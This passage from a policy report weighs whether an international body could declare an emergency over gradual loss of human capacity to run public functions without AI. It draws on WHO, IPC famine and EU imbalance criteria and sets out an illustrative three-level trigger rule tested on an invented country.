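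**Extraordinary event.** Anthropic's index shows the most dramatic change of any indicator, but an AI company can be expected to use more of its own AI, just as bacteria can be expected to become resistant to a widely used antibiotic. In the other indicator families, the most likely extraordinary event would be a discovery, such as a ministry switching off its software and finding that it cannot pay benefits.

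**Effects across borders.** When a benefits office hands its decisions to AI, the practice does not spread directly to offices in other countries, as a virus does through travellers. Competition between countries, which Kulveit and colleagues fear, would give it a way to spread, though there is no evidence yet of how strong that effect is. Dependence on a foreign supplier does have direct effects across borders, as the American restriction on Mythos showed.

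**Joint action.** The need for joint action depends on how the harm spreads. A government can train more assessors on its own, but it might need the support of several others to bargain with a global supplier or with the government that controls that supplier.

**Date and place.** A threshold can give a gradual decline a date. The hypothetical agency's unaided capacity fell below 1,000 claims a day soon after year 3, though an annual test might not detect this until almost a year later. If the reviewers had set the threshold at 1,500 claims to allow time for training, the agency would have crossed it more than a year earlier. The date therefore depends partly on the reviewers' choice of threshold.

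**Known response.** Refresher courses for assessors achieve less the longer an agency waits to offer them, whereas health workers can isolate an Ebola patient as effectively in the tenth month of an outbreak as in the first.

The agency's emergency could end when its staff had handled a full caseload unaided in two exercises. No similar test exists for the economy, because nobody has established what share of Anthropic's research AI could lead without reducing people's influence. Unlike the target for polio, the target cannot be zero, because few people want to do without AI altogether.

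Supplier dependence therefore meets the most criteria, but only because outages and withdrawals meet them. A 15-hour outage is not gradual disempowerment, and governments and companies already have ways of dealing with outages. Treating all four families as one event, as Harmer and colleagues did with climate change, would make it more plausible to call the event "extraordinary", but it would have no date, place or clear end.

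A combination of two indicator families fits the emergency criteria better. If a supplier stopped serving benefits agencies in six countries and none of the agencies had enough staff to take over, the event would have a date and known locations, cross borders, need a joint response and end when payments resumed. But the alarm would come years too late to prevent the loss of staff.

### The case for a declaration

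Supporters could argue that countries need a common signal because none wants to hold back alone. Whether a signal would help depends on what each country gains by handing its decisions to AI while the others keep human review. In a simple example, two countries can each keep effective human review or hand their decisions to AI. Each gets a benefit of 10 if both keep review and 6 if both hand over. A country that keeps review while the other hands over gets 4.

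If handing over alone brings a country 8, each would rather keep review as long as it expects the other to do so, because each gets 10 when both keep it. A declaration could create that expectation. If handing over alone brings 12, each country does better by handing over regardless of what the other does, and a declaration would change nothing unless penalties or payments came with it.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that keep people in charge will continue to fall behind, which resembles the second case. The objectors think the loss happens only once, which is closer to the first. So the people most worried about gradual disempowerment have the least reason to expect much from a declaration alone. The month lost after the COVID-19 declaration is also discouraging, since that danger was much easier to see than gradual disempowerment is.

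The other main argument is that by the time the loss is certain, nobody may be able to reverse it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to AI, whose dangers it describes as potentially irreversible but still uncertain. The principle holds that uncertainty is not a good reason to delay preventing serious harm. It has wide support in environmental and health law, but according to a source the paper cites, no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule of international law.

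The Zika declaration is a useful precedent for acting before proof. But doctors could already see the affected babies, and researchers knew which question they had to answer. For gradual disempowerment, no single study would show a committee that the danger was real or that it had passed.

Precaution is a good reason for governments to keep training assessors now, while it is relatively cheap. They could do that without declaring an emergency, so precaution supports early action more strongly than a declaration.

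### The case against a declaration

People disagree about whether delegating work to AI is harmful at all. Ebola is bad for patients whatever their politics, but one voter may see a fully automated benefits office as a loss of control while another sees an end to queues. Supporters of a declaration could reply that both voters might want to be able to change their minds, so a body could declare an emergency because delegation had become hard to reverse, without deciding whether it was good. This is the best reply available, but the hypothetical agency would have to pay 200 assessors to stay ready to do work that the software already does. Taxpayers who understood the risk could still reasonably refuse to fund them.

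A declaration could also undo some of the benefits of delegation. If it frightened governments into switching off software that grants building permits, residents might go back to paying bribes. The body could recommend keeping such systems and training people alongside them, but some governments ignored the WHO's travel advice in 2020 and might ignore this advice too.

The sovereignty objection is that a government's choice between officials and software is a domestic matter, whereas an outbreak threatens neighbouring countries. India reacted strongly to a claim about where a bacterium came from, and governments would probably react worse to a finding that their citizens had lost influence. Countries with free elections could add that their voters chose the arrangement.

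Supporters of international review can point out that 196 states have accepted a duty to report disease outbreaks, even embarrassing ones. They accepted it because each gains from the others' reports. A government gains much less from learning that a benefits office abroad cannot work without AI, unless its own benefits office uses the same supplier. In that case, it would learn of a risk to its own services and have a reason to share the same information in return. Sovereignty is therefore a weaker objection to joint monitoring of suppliers than to an international verdict on how a country governs itself.

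## Writing declaration criteria for a slow loss of influence

The WHO's regulations require an event, but other official bodies classify conditions that worsen over months or years. Food security analysts grade hunger on a five-step scale, with famine as the most severe level, and the European Commission checks EU economies every year for imbalances that could lead to a crisis. Both systems use written criteria and measured indicators, and both have operated long enough to show where such rules fail.

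### Famine as the top step of a scale

Famines build up slowly, and Action Against Hunger's *What is famine* describes them as always predictable. Analysts working in Somalia developed the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) in 2004 so that governments and aid agencies would describe hunger in the same terms. Analysts place an area in the worst phase that at least 20% of its households have reached, and compare this with rates of malnutrition and death. The thresholds below come from two guides by the American aid agency USAID, *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) Explainer for Acute Food Insecurity* (2022) and *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Explainer* (2018).

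| Phase of an area | Households | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | More than 80% in Phase 1 | Below 5% | Below 1 |
| 2. Stressed | At least 20% in Phase 2 or worse | 5–10% | Below 1 |
| 3. Crisis | At least 20% in Phase 3 or worse | 10–15% | Below 1 |
| 4. Emergency | At least 20% in Phase 4 or worse | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5. Famine | At least 20% in Phase 5 | 30% or more | 2 or more |

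A famine requires all three conditions to occur together in a specific place, as the World Food Programme's chief economist, Arif Husain, told UN News (2024). In a town of 50,000, the death threshold is 10 deaths a day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. Individual households can be in Phase 5 without a famine in their area, according to Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025). In a district of 10,000 households, 1,900 could be starving and the district would still be one step below famine.

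In most countries, a working group of government officials, UN agencies and charities agrees on the classification. If its analysis points to famine, the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists, checks whether the evidence is good enough. A famine classification creates no legal duties and works by attracting attention and money.

The death threshold delays the top classification. When the UN declared famine in Somalia in July 2011, about half of the roughly 260,000 deaths in that crisis had already occurred. Analysts had been warning for months, and Phases 3 and 4 are meant to prompt help sooner, but many donors waited for the famine declaration.

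The other recurring problem is data. In 2021 analysts estimated that about 350,000 people in and around Ethiopia's Tigray region were in Phase 5. The Ethiopian government did not endorse the analysis, and the committee had too little access to the region to establish whether a famine followed. In August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan. The Sudanese government denied the finding and withdrew from the IPC that December, just before the committee reported famine in more areas.

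IPC Global Partners' *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 3.0* (2019) added fuller rules for famine and for places that aid workers can barely reach. Analysts can classify a famine on "reasonable evidence" if they have clear data for two of the three conditions and good grounds to infer the third. The committee used this provision for Gaza in August 2025. According to UNICEF USA, health workers identified more than 12,000 acutely malnourished children there in July, six times as many as at the start of the year.

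Israel rejected the Gaza finding and accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%. The IPC replied that the 15% threshold was already in its rules and applied to a different measurement, the circumference of a child's upper arm. Few readers would have known that the IPC had two thresholds. A body that measured human influence in two ways would need to publish both thresholds well before it used either.

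A government could refuse access more easily in a review of AI than in a famine. Hungry people cross borders and talk to reporters, but nobody outside a tax office can see how many of its staff would pass a test without AI. A rule on partial evidence would therefore matter more. For example, a reviewer without individual test results could infer from a ministry's headcount and a failed restoration exercise that too few staff were qualified.

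### The EU's rule for a harmful trend

Before the 2008 financial crisis, EU economic rules concentrated on public deficits while private debt built up in several countries. The EU created the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure in 2011 to catch such problems earlier. The European Court of Auditors' *Audit of the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure (MIP)* (2018) quotes the legal definition of an imbalance, "any trend giving rise to macroeconomic developments" that harm an economy or could do so. Excessive imbalances are severe ones, including those that put the monetary union at risk. Because the definition covers trends, the Commission doesn't have to show that something happened on a particular day, the requirement that stopped the climate campaigners at the WHO.

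The procedure starts each autumn with the European Commission's screening document, the *Alert Mechanism Report*. The Commission's *Scoreboard* page lists 13 current indicators and 23 supporting ones. The thresholds include unemployment of 10%, government debt of 60% of GDP and a 9% rise in house prices in one year. Some thresholds vary with a country's circumstances. For example, labour costs per unit of output may rise 9% in three years in a country that uses the euro, but 12% in one that does not.

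EU law forbids "a mechanical reading of the scoreboard", so crossing these thresholds does not lead directly to a finding. Commission economists first carry out an in-depth review of each country that seems to be at risk, using visits, newer data and country-specific evidence. The commissioners then decide whether the country has no imbalances, imbalances or excessive imbalances. In *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis at the press conference* in June 2026, the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, gave three criteria: how grave the imbalances are, how they are changing and what the government is doing about them.

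That month the Commission cleared Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden, three of the seven countries it had reviewed. It found imbalances in Italy, Hungary and Slovakia, and excessive ones in Romania. Bion's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* reports what had changed in the cleared countries, such as household debt in the Netherlands and commercial property in Sweden. In November the Commission called for new reviews of the other four countries and Bulgaria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*.

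The Council, where EU governments vote, makes recommendations to countries with economic imbalances. If the imbalances are excessive, the Commission can propose a stricter procedure with a corrective plan. The country concerned has no vote, as the Netherlands Court of Audit's *EU macroeconomic surveillance* explains. *Regulation (EU) No 1174/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires a euro country that does not comply to make a deposit of 0.1% of its GDP, which can become a yearly fine. The penalty takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within 10 days, and the country gets that year's money back if it corrects the problem.

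Between 2012 and 2016, the Commission found excessive imbalances 16 times but never proposed the stricter procedure that could lead to a fine. The auditors saw little evidence to explain why. They and several of the people they consulted thought this had made the system less credible, though others wanted to reserve the procedure for very obvious cases. EU law had made the final step almost automatic but left politicians to decide whether to open the procedure. Romania, the only country with excessive imbalances in 2026, could not be fined because it does not use the euro.

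The auditors found the staff's advice on each country clear and consistent. The bigger problem was that the commissioners and their offices had no formal procedure for considering it. In 2015 the Commission moved Bulgaria up three levels of severity, largely because one bank had failed, and kept it there in 2016 although the risks had not materialised. The 2016 review of the United Kingdom found no imbalances, although the country had the EU's largest current-account deficit that year and its house prices were high and still rising. The Commission also changed its severity categories from five to six, then to a different six, then to four.

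The scoreboard also gave little early warning. Its data were two years old, many indicators were averages over several years, and any country with imbalances one year got an in-depth review the next, regardless of its scores. The European Commission (2024) has since changed the scoreboard again, because the law requires it to reassess the indicators and thresholds regularly. This keeps the scoreboard relevant but makes a country's record harder to follow.

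The part of the system most worth copying is that European Commission staff publish their technical assessment before the Commission announces its finding. For the *In-depth review for Romania* (2026), the assessment came out in May and the finding in June, so anyone who disagreed with the decision could compare it with the evidence.

### Minimum human participation

A few proposals already attach consequences to indicators of AI's effects. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. They give no numbers, but would set each minimum according to what makes decisions in that area legitimate and what would keep them reversible.

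On the hypothetical planning panel of three people and two copies of one AI model, one person could settle a case by voting with the model. A rule requiring at least two people in every decisive coalition would forbid this. The panel could comply without removing the model by requiring a majority that includes at least two human votes. The minimal coalitions would then be any two people with the model, or all three people without it, so the model would still influence decisions.

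This kind of minimum does not depend on any trend, so it would work from the first day, and an inspector could check it by reading the panel's rules. But an official who signs whatever the software recommends would satisfy a minimum of one person, so the body would need planted errors or time limits to show that the required people were actually deciding. A minimum that covers only voting would not stop software from choosing the options people vote on.

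### Worker support that starts automatically

The most detailed recent proposal for triggers is Anthropic's (2026) framework for American policy, published in June, which uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger.

| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, basic payments to people who have used it up, possible rules on the pace of displacement |
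| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes and redistribution to consider |

Some of the first-level measures start before any harm is visible, because investment accounts need years to grow. At the second level, Anthropic wants longer unemployment insurance to begin automatically and on the same terms in every state. It argues that the existing American programme, which dates from 1970, can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

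That programme also shows how a trigger that depends on the rate of change can fail. A state's unemployment rate usually has to be high and well above its level in the previous two years. If the rate rose from 5% to 9%, the extra benefits could stop after about two years even if unemployment stayed at 9%.

Anthropic's levels are imprecise for something meant to work automatically. An unemployment rate of 7% falls between two of them, and "historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. The company also sells the technology that might cause the displacement. It says it would pay its fair share, but it does not yet advocate any specific tax.

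Unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in the pandemic. This hardly matters for worker support, since people who lose their jobs need an income whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against a special scheme for workers displaced by AI for this reason. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues, however, that unemployment insurance was designed for temporary job loss and cannot support workers through a lasting change in the economy. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, favours policies that governments can scale up as AI's measured effects grow, because overreacting wastes money and underpreparing leaves workers without help.

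A declaration about AI could not ignore the cause in this way. It would also need other indicators, since a country could have 4% unemployment and still have no official able to overrule a benefits decision. But the worker-advocacy group NELP, in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, takes the pandemic as a warning against waiting for a crisis before acting, and that warning applies equally to a ministry that is losing its assessors.

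### An illustrative three-level rule

The following rule is this report's own illustration, and no organization has proposed it. Its main indicator is unaided capacity, the number of cases that qualified staff could decide without AI as a percentage of the cases that arrive. Annual reviews cover five public functions in each country.

| Level | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer monitoring | Capacity falls at two reviews in a row, by at least 20 points in total, or is 30 points below its level at the first review | Tests every six months, and a public plan for recruitment and training |
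| 2. In-depth review | Capacity is below 100%, and in a restoration exercise staff decide less than 90% of the normal caseload | Independent reviewers examine whether people could take the function back within a year |
| 3. Declaration | Reviewers have concluded that they could not, for at least three functions in each of at least five states | Duties for the states and their suppliers |

The 100% follows from arithmetic, but the other numbers are judgements. Level 1 requires a minimum size of fall because, if a steady office's results varied at random, one in six sequences of three reviews would show two falls in a row. The comparison with the first review is meant to catch slow losses. An office that loses 8 points a year would never lose 20 points in two reviews, but it would be 32 points down by the fifth.

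Belmark is an invented country, and the table shows its unaided capacity at the first five reviews.

| Function | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Caseload decided in the year 5 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 180% | 165% | 150% | 125% | 95% | 68% |
| Tax | 170% | 150% | 128% | 105% | 88% | 74% |
| Customs | 160% | 155% | 130% | 110% | 92% | 60% |
| Visas | 125% | 122% | 126% | 128% | 97% | 80% |
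| Hospital planning | 140% | 141% | 139% | 140% | 140% | 100% |

Benefits, tax and customs all reach Level 1 in year 3. Suppose training an assessor takes two years. If the benefits ministry had started recruiting at once, the new staff would have arrived in year 5, as capacity dropped below 100%. Suppose it instead published a plan but did not fund it. In year 5 all three functions reach Level 2, and the reviewers conclude that human staff could not take back any of them within a year.

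Belmark now has enough findings to count towards a declaration, but only three other states do, so there is no declaration until a fifth qualifies in year 7. By then Belmark has lacked the staff to run its benefits system unaided for two years. Level 3 comes late for the same reason a famine declaration does, and the rule's practical value depends mostly on whether anyone acts at Level 1.

**The false alarm.** Belmark's visa office is healthy. Four-fifths of its officers can work unaided, which gives it a capacity of 125%. In year 5 the reviewers test 40 officers and happen to draw a weak group. Only 25 pass, so the reviewers estimate capacity at about 97%. The restoration exercise then falls in a week when many officers have flu. The office goes straight to Level 2, and three months later the in-depth review clears it.

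A sample this unlucky would occur about once in 125 tests of an office like this. If all 965 functions in 193 states were like it, the body would expect about eight such results at every review. If one healthy office in ten also failed the exercise by accident, fewer than one a year on average would reach an in-depth review this way. That rate of false alarms seems tolerable, provided that nobody treats the opening of a review as a verdict.

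The rule never flags hospital planning, which looks the best of the five functions, because it measures whether people can make decisions and not what they can choose from. Belmark's planners can process every application by hand, and they do so in the exercise. But software chooses the three sites they consider for each new hospital, and the exercise uses shortlists that the software drew up the week before. The planners haven't seen a full list of sites since year 1. Starting each exercise from the original applications would expose the problem, if the reviewers knew that the software drew up the shortlists.

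### Who may declare

The UN Scientific Panel on AI could supply evidence under its current mandate but could not make a finding. A new body could follow the WHO and let one official decide after taking expert advice, which is quick but exposes that person to pressure from every affected government. It could instead follow the EU and leave the decision to politicians, who may never want to make it.

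A better arrangement would have independent reviewers publish the finding, as the Famine Review Committee does, and leave governments to decide what to do about it. If the criteria were met and the body made no declaration within, say, 60 days, it would have to publish its reasons. The European auditors recommended something similar for the Commission. Such a rule would not force anyone to act, but it would have made 16 unexplained decisions public.

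Governments could go further and let a declaration take effect unless a large majority of them voted it down. The states concerned would have no vote. The EU agreed to its version of this rule during a debt crisis, among countries that mostly shared a currency. States with less in common would be much less likely to accept it.

### A state, a sector or the world

The finding of famine in Zamzam put one camp, not all of Sudan, in Phase 5. A finding on Belmark could likewise cover only its customs service, which would be more useful than a verdict on the whole country because the customs service needs the staff.

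The illustrative declaration combines these narrow findings badly in some cases. If 40 states each lost only the ability to run their tax systems, the result would be 40 findings and no declaration, while five states with three findings each would trigger a declaration with only 15. A second route to a declaration could cover a single sector, for instance when ten states that depend on the same supplier have all lost the same function. A declaration about the whole world would make sense only if the findings covered most large states and several sectors, and it would give an individual ministry very little guidance.

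### What duties follow

Sudan left the IPC over findings that carried no penalty, so a body that could fine governments would probably lose access to the ones it most needed to inspect. Governments would more easily accept duties to keep a minimum number of qualified staff, repeat the exercises and publish the results. Suppliers could have duties too, such as handing over records in a format another system can read and giving a year's notice before withdrawing a service.

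Funding would help more than a fine. A fund could pay half the cost of training assessors as soon as a poor country reached Level 1, with the payment triggered automatically, as in the proposed worker support. A ministry might then let its staffing decline to qualify, so the fund would need to limit payment to people who passed the unaided test and stayed in the job.

### When the declaration ends

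An IPC classification covers a stated period, after which analysts must reassess. In December 2025, after a ceasefire had allowed more food into Gaza, they found that no part of it was still in famine, although most of its people still faced severe hunger. A declaration about human influence could likewise expire after two years unless new exercises supported it. This would avoid an open-ended alarm, as with polio, and a label that remains after the reasons for it are gone, as in Bulgaria's case.

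The value that ends a finding should be higher than the value that starts it. If both were 100%, an office whose capacity moved between 98% and 102% would enter and leave the list every year. Belmark's benefits ministry might have to reach 120% at two reviews in a row and pass both exercises, then stay under closer monitoring until its trainees have some experience.

A finding could also end if Belmark's parliament decided, after a public debate, that it would rather spend money on nurses than on keeping people able to run customs by hand. The body could accept this and close the finding, since the choice belongs to Belmark. It could also keep the finding open, because the next parliament could not quickly reverse the decision. A fair compromise would be to record the decision, stop asking for more staff, and keep publishing how long a reversal would take.
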